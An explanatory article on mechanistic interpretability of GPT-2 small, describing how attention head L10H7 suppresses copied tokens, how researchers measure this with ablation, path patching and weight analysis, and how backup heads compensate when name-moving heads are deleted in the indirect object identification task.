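# Copy suppression and self-repair: attention heads that lower copied names and heads that take over after deletion

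## How a language model picks a name from its context, and how researchers test which part did it

Copy suppression and self-repair are effects researchers have found in transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. In copy suppression, a component late in the model lowers the score of a word that earlier components have just copied from the text. In self-repair, later components make up for part of the damage when an experimenter deletes an earlier one. Both findings come from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by studying its individual parts. Both complicate the field's standard experiment, which is to delete a part and see what breaks.

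Much of the detailed evidence comes from testing GPT-2 small on sentences that researchers generate from a handful of templates. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards. Researchers need separate evidence to determine whether larger models behave the same way on ordinary text.

### The names task

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences like this to test how GPT-2 small handles names. The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", or the names task for short. They liked it because a person can write down a rule that solves it: list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They made their prompts by filling 15 templates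 with random first names, places and objects, and they used both orders of the two names so that position alone did not reveal the answer.

Every name the researchers used is a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and predicts. A token can be a word or a fragment of one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Because each name is one token, the model gives its whole answer in one prediction.

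That prediction starts out as a list of logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2). A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities that add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so a single logit means little by itself. The usual measure compares two:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

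This is also the margin of the right name over the wrong one. Because of the exponential, a margin of *d* makes Mary e^*d* times as probable as John, so she is the more probable name whenever *d* is positive. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean margin of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name was more probable than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of prompts.

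The margin measures only part of the prediction, though. The right name's mean probability was 49 percent, so about half the probability went to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7 percent, far below 99.3. The two figures are compatible if that paper counts an answer as correct only when the right name scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, use the term forced-choice accuracy for the easier test, in which the right name only has to score higher than the other name. Most work on copying and suppression compares the two names, and the margin is the right measure for that.

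### The residual stream and the attention heads

GPT-2 small keeps one vector of 768 numbers for each token position in the prompt. The vector begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every component reads from it and adds its output back in.

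Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to". Only attention heads can carry the identity of "Mary" to that position from near the start of the sentence. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Researchers label them by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

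What a head does splits into two questions, where it looks and what it writes once it has looked there. Elhage and colleagues showed that separate matrices settle them. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the residual stream at the current position with the residual stream at each position up to and including it, and gives every pair a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") is a fixed linear map from what stands at an attended position to what the head will write. Writing A(i, j) for the attention that position i pays to position j, and x(j) for the residual stream at j, the head adds this to the stream at i:

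head output at i = sum over j of A(i, j) × OV · x(j)

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording where every head attends, and running it again with those attention patterns fixed. In the simplified models they studied, which have no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the attention patterns.

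In the names task, two heads at "to" could both put most of their attention on "Mary", but one could raise the logit of "Mary" while the other lowers it. Their attention patterns would look the same, so researchers would have to examine the OV circuits to tell them apart. GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds.

The QK circuit reads the residual stream at "to", which by the later layers contains whatever earlier heads have written there. Where a late head attends can therefore depend on which name an early head has already copied, so changing the early head may change where the late one attends.

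### Reading a prediction from the middle of the model

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at "to" into logits. Each token has its own direction in this matrix, and the token's logit measures how far the final vector points along it. Since the final vector is a sum of everything the components wrote, the margin is a sum too:

margin ≈ sum over components of (component's output) · (direction of Mary − direction of John)

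Each term is one component's share. Calculating a head's share this way is called direct logit attribution. The equation is approximate because GPT-2 rescales the final vector before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation. Wang and colleagues left this scaling out of their projections after finding that approximating it was complicated and gave similar results.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that this additive structure makes the logit difference a more natural unit than probability. A component that always lowered the logit of the repeated name, John, by 1 would add exactly 1 to Mary's margin, whatever the rest of the model was doing. Measured in probability, the same component would look important on some prompts and negligible on others. They estimate that adding 2 to a name's logit can raise its probability by one percentage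 point or forty, depending on the starting point. They also warn that the logit difference can grow because Mary's logit rose or because John's fell, and that telling which requires looking at the separate logits.

The logit lens applies the same unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. In an Eiffel Tower example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Researchers who study copy suppression use the lens to see which token the earlier layers have already made most likely. The method is rough, because later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information they depend on may never show up as a top-ranked token.

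*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of openly available models. Even where the output looks sensible, middle layers may represent a feature differently from the last layer, and the unembedding fits only the last. Direct logit attribution has the same problem. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that the problem gets worse farther from the unembedding. They think this is why earlier studies, which relied heavily on direct logit attribution, found compensating components only in late layers.

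### Deleting, swapping and freezing

Researchers use the logit lens and direct logit attribution only to observe the model. To find out whether the answer depends on a component, they change that component's output and run the rest of the model.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This can disrupt later components, which may depend on the average output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues built theirs from the same templates with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". A copying head's average over such prompts still carries the information that a name is coming,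 but not which name. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt.

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which means recording an activation in one run and inserting it into another. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the transfer changes what the experiment tests. Suppose a researcher takes a head's output from a prompt with other names and inserts it into the run on the Mary and John sentence. If the preference for Mary collapses, the output it replaced was necessary for that preference, given everything else in the run. If the researcher instead inserts the head's output from the Mary and John run into the altered run and the preference for Mary comes back, that output was sufficient to restore it, but neither result implies the other.

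The choice of the other prompt matters just as much. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps both names in the prompt but swaps their roles, so patching from that prompt picks out components that track which name is the answer. Replacing all the names picks out the broader set of components that handle names at all. Patching won't reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, however much the model relies on it.

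When an experimenter ablates a head in the middle of the model, its own contribution drops out of the sum. Every later component also receives a different input and may write something different in response. Researchers can separate these two effects by freezing the later components, which means holding each one at the value it had in the undisturbed run so that it can't react. The margin then changes only by what the ablated head itself wrote straight to the logits, which is the head's direct effect. The total effect is the change in the margin when all the later components are free to react.

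A head's direct effect can be much larger than its total effect. Suppose the margin is 3.5, and one head directly supplies 2 of it. Ablating that head while keeping later components frozen lowers the margin to 1.5. Suppose that when the later components are free to react, the margin falls only to 3. The direct effect is then 2 but the total effect is 0.5, because the later components changed their output by 1.5 in Mary's favour, and this change is self-repair. Someone who looked only at the total effect would conclude that the head barely mattered.

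Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with a method they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the version with three unrelated names, and record the activations of both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with every attention head frozen except the one under study, which takes its value from the unrelated-names run.
3. Read the logits from the residual stream that results, and compare the margin with the original one.

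The second step does not freeze the MLPs, so a "direct" effect in their sense includes any effect the head's output has through the MLPs. Direct logit attribution leaves that part out, so the two methods can give different numbers for the same head.

### What a circuit claim asserts

Researchers combine such experiments to support a claim about a circuit, which is a specific set of components, with the connections between them, that causes a particular behaviour. For the names task, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. To test the claim, they mean-ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, left the MLPs alone, and found that 87 percent of the margin remained.

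A figure like that shows that the 26 heads can do most of the job when the others carry no information about the names, but other heads might be able to do it too. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked that a circuit be complete, meaning that it should keep behaving like the full model when an experimenter removes the same heads from both. Heimersheim and Nanda add that circuit claims hold only for the kind of prompt used in the test, and that researchers seldom claim to have found the smallest possible circuit.

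In the names task, Wang and colleagues found heads that attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the end of the sentence as the answer. They also found heads that attend to the same name and lower its logit. When they deleted the three main copying heads together, the margin fell by only 5 percent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later connected this small drop to the heads that lower the name, since those heads have less to lower once the copying heads are gone. Copying alone doesn't explain what lowers a candidate after earlier parts of the model have copied it, or what happens to the answer when an experimenter removes the copying heads.

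## A head in GPT-2 small that lowers whatever has just been copied

L10H7 is the strongest of the heads in GPT-2 small that lower a copied name. Lowering the name looks counterproductive on the names task, because that name is the right answer. Wang and colleagues found the head on that task and classed it as a negative name mover. McDougall and colleagues then studied it on ordinary web text and concluded that it mainly performs copy suppression, whatever the text is about, and that lowering "Mary" is one instance of this.

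### From "love" to "war"

Their main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". L10H7 comes into it like this:

1. Components in the earlier layers copy. At "and", they predict "love", which is already in the sentence.
2. L10H7 reads that prediction from the residual stream and attends back to "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Ablating L10H7 makes the model continue with "love" again. The three steps don't act on "war" directly. Its probability rises only because softmax redistributes the probability that "love" loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "love" has a probability of 50 percent and "war" 25 percent before the head acts. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 reduces its probability to 27 percent and raises that of "war" to 37 percent. The probability of every other word rises by the same factor as that of "war".

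The head does the same in text that wasn't written to test it. McDougall and colleagues took their examples from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the word likely to be copied is "Adobe", but the actual next word is "passwords". Another passage mentions a tourist area in Beijing and continues "A university in", where the copied word would be "Beijing" but the text has "Northeastern". In both cases the head lowers the repeated word's score, and the model's prediction improves.

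To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, the team also drew a sample. They ablated L10H7 and measured how much the loss rose at each token. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.) They then sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if a token from the context met three conditions: it was among the ten most likely next tokens according to the logit lens just before L10H7 acts, it was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most. Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three conditions.

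That's a good result for a definition with three parts, but the sample contains only cases where the head had a large effect. It doesn't show what L10H7 does on the other 95 percent of predictions, or whether the pattern comes from the head's weights or from something about those texts.

### What the weights contain

Most of L10H7's effect on the loss is direct, which makes the head's OV circuit unusually easy to interpret. One can calculate what L10H7 would do to every logit after attending to any given token, without running the model on any text:

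OV table = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E is the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token. MLP₀ is the first layer's MLP, W_OV is L10H7's OV matrix, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The product has one row and one column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Column *i* lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to token *i*, ignoring layer normalisation's scaling. The diagonal entry in that column is the effect on token *i*'s own logit.

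The formula includes MLP₀ because later components in GPT-2 small seem to read a token's identity mostly from MLP₀'s output. McDougall and colleagues checked this by deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream right after MLP₀. The average loss across 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

If L10H7 suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entries should be strongly negative. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. An entry would rank that low by chance about one time in 5,000. For 98.86 percent of tokens, the diagonal entry is in the lowest 5 percent. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

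The calculation assumes that the head attends to a single token and that nothing else has mixed into that token's position. Real text doesn't always meet these assumptions, so the team also looked at pairs of positions in OpenWebText where more than 10 percent of L10H7's attention from one position went to the other. In 78.24 percent of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head lowered most, not far below the figure from the weights alone.

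In 42 percent of the pairs, though, the attended token was in the bottom ten but some other token fell further. McDougall and colleagues found that this other token was nearly always a variant of the attended one: a plural, a different capitalisation, another form of the verb, or the same word with a space in front. Simple rules for such relations covered 90 percent of these cases. In an article about private "prisons", for example, the head suppresses "prison". In a recipe that begins with "Wrap", it suppresses "wrapping" where the text has "sealing". Related tokens have similar vectors, but the researchers think this explains only part of the effect. They suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants, which they call semantic copy suppression.

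The QK circuit gets a similar treatment. The question here is where L10H7 attends when the model is predicting a given token:

QK table = W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

Each row now stands for a token that the model predicts at the current position, and each column for a token that might appear earlier in the text. Each entry is the attention score between the two. Copy suppression requires the head to attend to an earlier "love" when the model predicts "love", so the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, as it is in 95.72 percent of rows.

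That number could also come from a head that simply matches similar vectors. GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to embed and to unembed tokens, so the vector for predicting "love" is the same as the vector for having read it, and such a head would also produce a strong diagonal. In a sentence, however, it would attend from "and" to an earlier "and", whereas L10H7 attends from "and" to "love".

McDougall and colleagues tested whether L10H7 only detects repeated tokens by changing the query side of the formula. They replaced the vector for a predicted token with MLP₀(W_E), the model's representation of the current input token. Both sides then held the same kind of vector, so a head that only detected repeated tokens should have had a diagonal at least as strong as before. But L10H7's diagonal entries ranked much lower in their rows. In heads that do detect repeated tokens, such as L3H0, the diagonal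 is stronger when both sides represent input tokens. L10H7's weights are therefore consistent with searching for the token the model is about to predict.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

The weight tables show that L10H7 can suppress copies, but not how much of its activity on real text is copy suppression. To measure that, the team designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression, and checked how much the model's predictions changed. A small change would mean that the ablation removed little of importance.

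The team calls the method copy suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA. It treats the vector from each attended position separately and restricts the head in two ways:

1. On the QK side, keep only the vectors from source tokens that the model already predicts. The cut-off is the top 5 percent of source tokens, ranked by the probability that the logit lens gives them at the current position. Replace the rest with their averages.
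2. On the OV side, take each remaining vector and keep only the part that lies along its own source token's unembedding direction. If that part would raise the token's logit, discard it.

In "All's fair in love and", the first restriction keeps the vector from "love" because the model strongly predicts "love" at that point. The second restriction then keeps only that vector's effect on the logit of "love".

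To compare predictions before and after, McDougall and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With *p* for a token's original probability and *q* for its probability after the ablation:

D = sum over tokens of p · log(p / q)

D is zero when the two distributions are identical. The team averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA and for an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and defined:

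effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

With both restrictions in place, the result was 76.9 percent, meaning that CSPA moved the model's predictions 23.1 percent as far as removing the head's direct contribution entirely did. The figure is not the share of cases in which the head suppresses copies.

The QK restriction alone preserved 95.2 percent, so L10H7 does very little by attending to tokens that the model isn't predicting. The filter is loose, though, and lets through about 50 tokens in a context of 1,000. The OV restriction alone preserved 81.1 percent and accounts for most of the loss in the combined figure. Semantic suppression probably explains some of that loss, because keeping only the effect along "prisons" discards part of what the head does to "prison".

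The account works best on the predictions that the head affects most. McDougall and colleagues sorted predictions into 100 groups by how much mean-ablating the head changed them, and CSPA explained 88.1 percent of the head's effect in the most affected group.

The team applied the same restrictions to every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, but the restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect for many heads that nobody regards as copy suppressors. The 76.9 percent is therefore best judged against a baseline well above zero, which makes it less impressive than it first looks.

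The result also depends on the measure. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives most weight to tokens that were already likely. If a head changes the probability of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, the loss can change a lot while the divergence barely changes. McDougall and colleagues recalculated the result using the loss instead. CSPA explained 82 percent of the effect when gains and losses on different predictions could cancel, but only 45 percent when they counted the absolute size of each change. They attribute the low figure to a long tail of predictions on which L10H7 isn't much use to the model. In the group with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute measure was 73.3 percent.

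### The part of the signal that isn't the prediction

The QK result shows that L10H7 attends to tokens the model predicts. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the head finds these tokens by reading the prediction itself, meaning the part of the residual stream along the token's unembedding direction, and this explanation mostly failed.

They recalculated L10H7's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's direction. This version preserved 25 percent, compared with 95.2 percent, which is the relevant figure because they left the OV side unchanged.

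The worst failures often involved proper nouns. The real head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified version did. The team then let the simplified version use the directions of related tokens as well, and fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary to correct its attention scores. These changes raised the figure to 61 percent. Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still moved by a sizeable amount, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word.

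McDougall and colleagues think this more likely means that CSPA missed ordinary cases of copy suppression than that L10H7 has another function. On the predictions where the head mattered most, they removed either the part of the signal along the unembedding direction or the part perpendicular to it. The two removals tended to reduce attention on the same prompts. If the perpendicular part served a separate purpose, there should have been more prompts where only one removal mattered.

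Results were similar on sentences from the names task. Adding more of the right name's unembedding direction to what L10H7 reads makes it attend more to that name, so the direction has a causal effect. But the heads that copy the name also write something else, which was slightly more important for drawing L10H7's attention. The team doesn't know what this other part represents. The three-step description therefore predicts where L10H7 will attend much better than it explains how the head locates that position.

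### Right answers get lowered too

L10H7 responds to a token that is both predicted and present in the context, and none of the three steps depends on whether that token is correct. The head therefore helps when copying would be a mistake, as with "Adobe", but does harm when copying gives the right answer, as with "Mary". On the names task, though, the suppression isn't strong enough to change the model's top choice.

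On ordinary text too, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7's direct effect worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Heads L8H10 and L9H5 harm the majority of predictions but still lower the loss on average, because their improvements are larger than the harm they do.

When a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, some heads shift the answer back towards the learned fact. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a 2025 reproducibility study, attributes this effect to general copy suppression rather than to detecting false statements, on the evidence that strengthening these heads can also inhibit correct facts.

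Lowering copied words improves predictions if earlier components are too sure of their copies, even if the head can't tell which copies are wrong. In the invented example, the model initially gives "love" a probability of 50 percent. Lowering its logit by 1 adds 0.62 to the loss whenever "love" is right and subtracts 0.38 whenever any other word is right. This reduces the average loss as long as "love" is right less than 38 percent of the time.

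To look for this directly, McDougall and colleagues first measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Most heads lower the entropy of the final prediction. L10H7 raises it more than any other head, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also stand out for raising it.

They then measured calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives its predictions a probability of 70 percent, it is right 70 percent of the time. Their overconfidence score compares the model's departure from perfect calibration with that of a model that is always completely certain. A score of 0 means perfect calibration, and 1 means the model is as overconfident as possible. By this score, L10H7's direct effect makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most heads make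 it more so.

According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This is most likely a mistake. The appendix's other statements and the mechanism itself all suggest that the head reduces overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more overconfident.

### Why training might produce such a head

Training only rewards better predictions, so it isn't obvious why it would produce one component that copies and another that undoes some of the copying, instead of a model that copies less in the first place. McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why, and offer three theories that they label as speculative.

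One theory is that negative heads form to curb overconfidence in general. Extra confidence brings less benefit as a prediction approaches certainty. Raising a token's probability from 99 to 99.9 percent lowers the loss by about 0.01 if that token is right. If another token is right, its probability has shrunk tenfold and the loss rises by 2.3. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, but they would also fit a head that formed for another reason and reduces overconfidence as a side effect.

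Another theory, more specific to copying, is that later heads learn to correct early heads that copy too readily. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text. Early heads may learn this as a crude rule, which would produce mistakes such as "All's fair in love and love." The team suggested testing the theory by checking models saved at intervals during training to see whether negative heads form as copying emerges. Dahiya and Blondin have since done this kind of test on three Pythia models, which were released with saved training checkpoints, and found that harmful copying comes first and helpful suppression later.

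The remaining theory is that negative heads might form to cancel a tendency to repeat whatever the model has just read. GPT-2 small starts out with this tendency because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's embedding already points towards predicting that same token. But negative heads also occur in models with two separate matrices. The theory might still help to explain why the strongest examples the team found were in GPT-2 small and in Stanford's retrained versions of it, all of which use one matrix for both.

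The exceptions in the OV table don't help to choose between the theories. L10H7 largely does not suppress function words like "of" and "the". These words have short unembedding vectors, so the model may be less prone to overconfidence about them, and the shared matrix gives them little tendency to repeat. Seeing "of" once also doesn't make another "of" much more likely, so copying it in early heads would do little to improve predictions.

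*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes tiny models, trained only to sort lists, that develop one head that copies and another that suppresses the same tokens. These two heads work side by side, so the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's mistakes. In GPT-2 small, the suppressing head comes later and can use the copying heads' output. The suppressing head in the sorting models seems to act as a fixed adjustment to the dominant copying head, and the paper concludes that it helps to calibrate that head. This makes it harder to treat error correction as the only reason such heads exist. But a head that has no access to the prediction lacks the second of the three steps, so it may be a different mechanism with a similar output.

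McDougall and colleagues also warn that a head's main use after training may differ from the reason it first formed. For instance, L10H7 might have begun by suppressing exact repeats and only later come to suppress related words. Measurements on a finished model can't show whether this happened. The researchers did show that copy-suppressing heads can form without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and might be suspected of producing odd arrangements of opposing heads. Pythia has such heads, and its developers trained it without dropout.

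### Other tasks and other models

An artificial task gives the strongest sign that copy suppression isn't limited to sentences about names. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head predicts B. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that some large models also contain heads with the opposite effect, which attend to B and lower the model's prediction of it. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

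A copy-suppressing head can act as an anti-induction head without a specialised procedure for finding the earlier A and the token after it. Once an induction head has predicted B, which is already in the context, the copy-suppressing head will attend to B and lower that prediction.

To test the connection, the team gave each head two scores, one for how much it lowers the right name on the names task and one for how much it works against copying in repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads that scored positive on both, the two scores were strongly correlated across several families of models. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 ranked first on both. Random tokens have no grammar or indirect objects, so what these heads do can't be specific to names. The correlation leaves out heads that scored positive on only one measure, so it is weaker evidence of how often a head shows one behaviour without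 the other.

The evidence is thinner for other models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK calculation on every head in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. The two heads with the clearest pattern were among the three that most strongly lower the right name on the names task. These two independent tests agree well, but nobody ran the full ablation on GPT-2 Medium, so there is no figure comparable to 76.9 percent. The team also found weaker cases in Pythia.

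In larger models, they found no head as clean as L10H7 when they projected outputs onto unembedding directions. In Llama models they often found heads whose OV matrices had mostly negative eigenvalues, which roughly means that the heads write the reverse of what they read. Suppression heads would be expected to do this, but it is far from enough to show that these heads respond to a copied prediction. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* reports that the heads it studied become more specialised by subject in larger models, so a single head that suppresses nearly everything may be a feature of small models.

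Oskin's later and much broader search for suppression, reported in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), found almost none. It covered 18 models of between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, and split each prediction into contributions from individual components. Contributions against the predicted token were widespread, and at the median they added up to seven times the net contribution in its favour. But they were spread thinly over very many components, and Oskin attributes them mostly to routine maintenance of the residual stream. A negative effect on some token is therefore not enough to call a head a suppressor. L10H7 qualifies because its weights make it lower the tokens it attends to, and attend to the tokens the model is predicting.

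Oskin then asked whether models have circuits that in effect mark a token as the wrong answer. For each model, he collected a hundred pairs of passages that share their last four tokens but lead the model to different confident predictions. The token predicted for one passage is therefore a plausible wrong answer for the other. If models use suppression to choose between the two, something should lower the wrong token's score.

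He found no sign of it. The losing token still received a positive net push in at least 95 percent of pairs, and the winning token received a larger one, by a median of three to five logits. The components pushing against the loser were no stronger than those pushing against any other token. Removing eight of the main components supporting the winner changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of the main components opposing the loser made the loser win in only 8 to 26 percent, and would have helped any other token as much.

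This doesn't overturn the findings about L10H7. Oskin's pairs didn't require the losing token to appear in the passage, and a copy-suppressing head acts only on tokens that do. A suppressed token can also keep a positive net push, as "Mary" does on the names task, where it remains the model's first choice. The components he removed were also very small. He counted each of the 64 channels in a GPT-2 small attention head as a separate component, so removing eight would leave most of L10H7 in place.

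Even a test that removed all of L10H7 could miss part of its contribution, because a second head, L11H10, also suppresses copies and reads the residual stream after L10H7 has written to it. L10H7 normally weakens the prediction of "love" before it reaches L11H10, so deleting L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress "love" more. McDougall and colleagues traced up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss to this connection.

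Oskin's results count against generalizing from L10H7 to the claim that language models usually choose between two candidates by pushing the wrong one down. In his models, the winning candidate generally wins because of the support it receives. He left out Pythia because its attention heads and MLPs run in parallel within each layer, and his method assumes they run one after the other. The omission matters because McDougall and colleagues found their weaker cases in Pythia, and Dahiya and Blondin found heads there that lower the repeated name. No one has yet repeated the full L10H7 analysis, with both weight tables and the ablation, on a head in a large model.

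## Deleting the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small

On the names task, L10H7 lowers "Mary" because other heads have already copied that name. Wang and colleagues found those heads by working backwards from the logits. They path-patched each head to find those that changed the margin directly, then looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and repeated this until they reached heads that compare the names in the sentence. They found 26 heads in seven groups. The table shows what each group does with "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

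| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second John to the first and mark him as repeated |
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy the first John's identity onto the token after him |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second John to that next token, which also marks him as repeated |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend from "to" to the second John and steer the name movers away from him |
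| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from "to" to Mary and raise her logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend from "to" to Mary and lower her logit |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly copy names, and matter more once the name movers are gone |

### From two Johns to one Mary

The circuit predicts Mary by ruling out John. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads both detect that the name John occurs twice. Induction heads normally predict that a word will be followed by whatever followed it last time, but here their output serves as a pointer to the first John. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how it comes to do that.

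The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information on. At "to", they put about half of their attention on the second John, and their output changes the name movers' queries. When the team replaced this effect on the queries with its value from a prompt with unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first John and less to Mary.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the S-inhibition heads transmit who John is or where he stands. They built prompts in which one of these signals was wrong and patched the heads' output from those prompts into the original run. Swapping the two names in the opening clause, for example, keeps the repeated name the same but moves its first occurrence. A simple sum fitted the results well:

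margin ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Position is 1 when the signal points to the first John and −1 when it points to Mary. Identity is 1 for John, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for Mary. John's position therefore has more than twice the effect of his name. With both signals reversed, the measured margin was −3.16, because the name movers attended to John and copied his name. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads from prompts with altered positions did at least 88 percent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them from prompts where only the name changed did less than 8 percent as much.

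The name movers copy the name. On average they put 59 percent of their attention on Mary, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that they copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

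If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. Mary's margin over John fell to 1.23, and the model preferred John 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, the margin was 3.64 and the model preferred John only 0.4 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

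### Why two heads lower the right answer

The search that found the name movers also found two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, whose outputs raised the margin when replaced. These negative name movers attend to Mary like the name movers do, but their output lowers the logit of her name. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

L10H7 suppresses whatever earlier components have copied, whether or not this helps solve the names task. Here the name movers have copied Mary, so L10H7 suppresses Mary.

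On this account, ablating the negative heads should have much less effect when the name movers are gone. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested this with 128 pairs of names in eight sentence forms. Mean-ablating the two negative heads raised the margin by 2.27, and mean-ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.30. If the effects were independent, ablating both groups would have raised the margin by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. Once the name movers were gone, ablating the negative heads therefore raised the margin by 0.44 instead of 2.27. Some suppression would remain if the backup heads were still copying Mary. Zero ablation gave the same pattern, with a slightly smaller gap between the expected and actual results.

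But the negative heads can suppress a name more even when the name movers copy it less. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines cases where GPT-2 small wrongly prefers John to Mary. In 35 of 137 such cases, changing only the keys at Mary's position reproduced the mistake. These keys determine how well her position matches what the name-moving heads look for. The changed keys made the name movers retrieve Mary less and the negative name movers retrieve her more.

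According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), GPT-2 medium has a negative head, L19H1, that helps on this task by attending to the repeated name and lowering John. So even within the GPT-2 family, not every negative head lowers the right answer. The heads that steer L19H1 are mostly different from those that steer the model's name movers.

### The margin that barely fell

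Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated all three known name movers at once, the deletion that lowered the margin by only 5 percent.

They then repeated the path-patching search in the damaged model. Heads that had raised Mary's margin only slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative heads lowered it less, and L10H7 now raised it. Some of the heads that now raised the margin were S-inhibition heads. Of the rest, eight weren't already in a group and moved the margin by more than 2 percent, and the team called these backup name movers. They described the cut-off as arbitrary and said the exact choice made little difference to the circuit.

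The eight backup heads behave differently from one another before the deletion, so "backup" better describes what they contribute afterward than any shared function. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 closely resemble weak name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to Mary and John and copy both. L11H2 attends more to the first John, and L9H7 copies the second John, which is the wrong answer.

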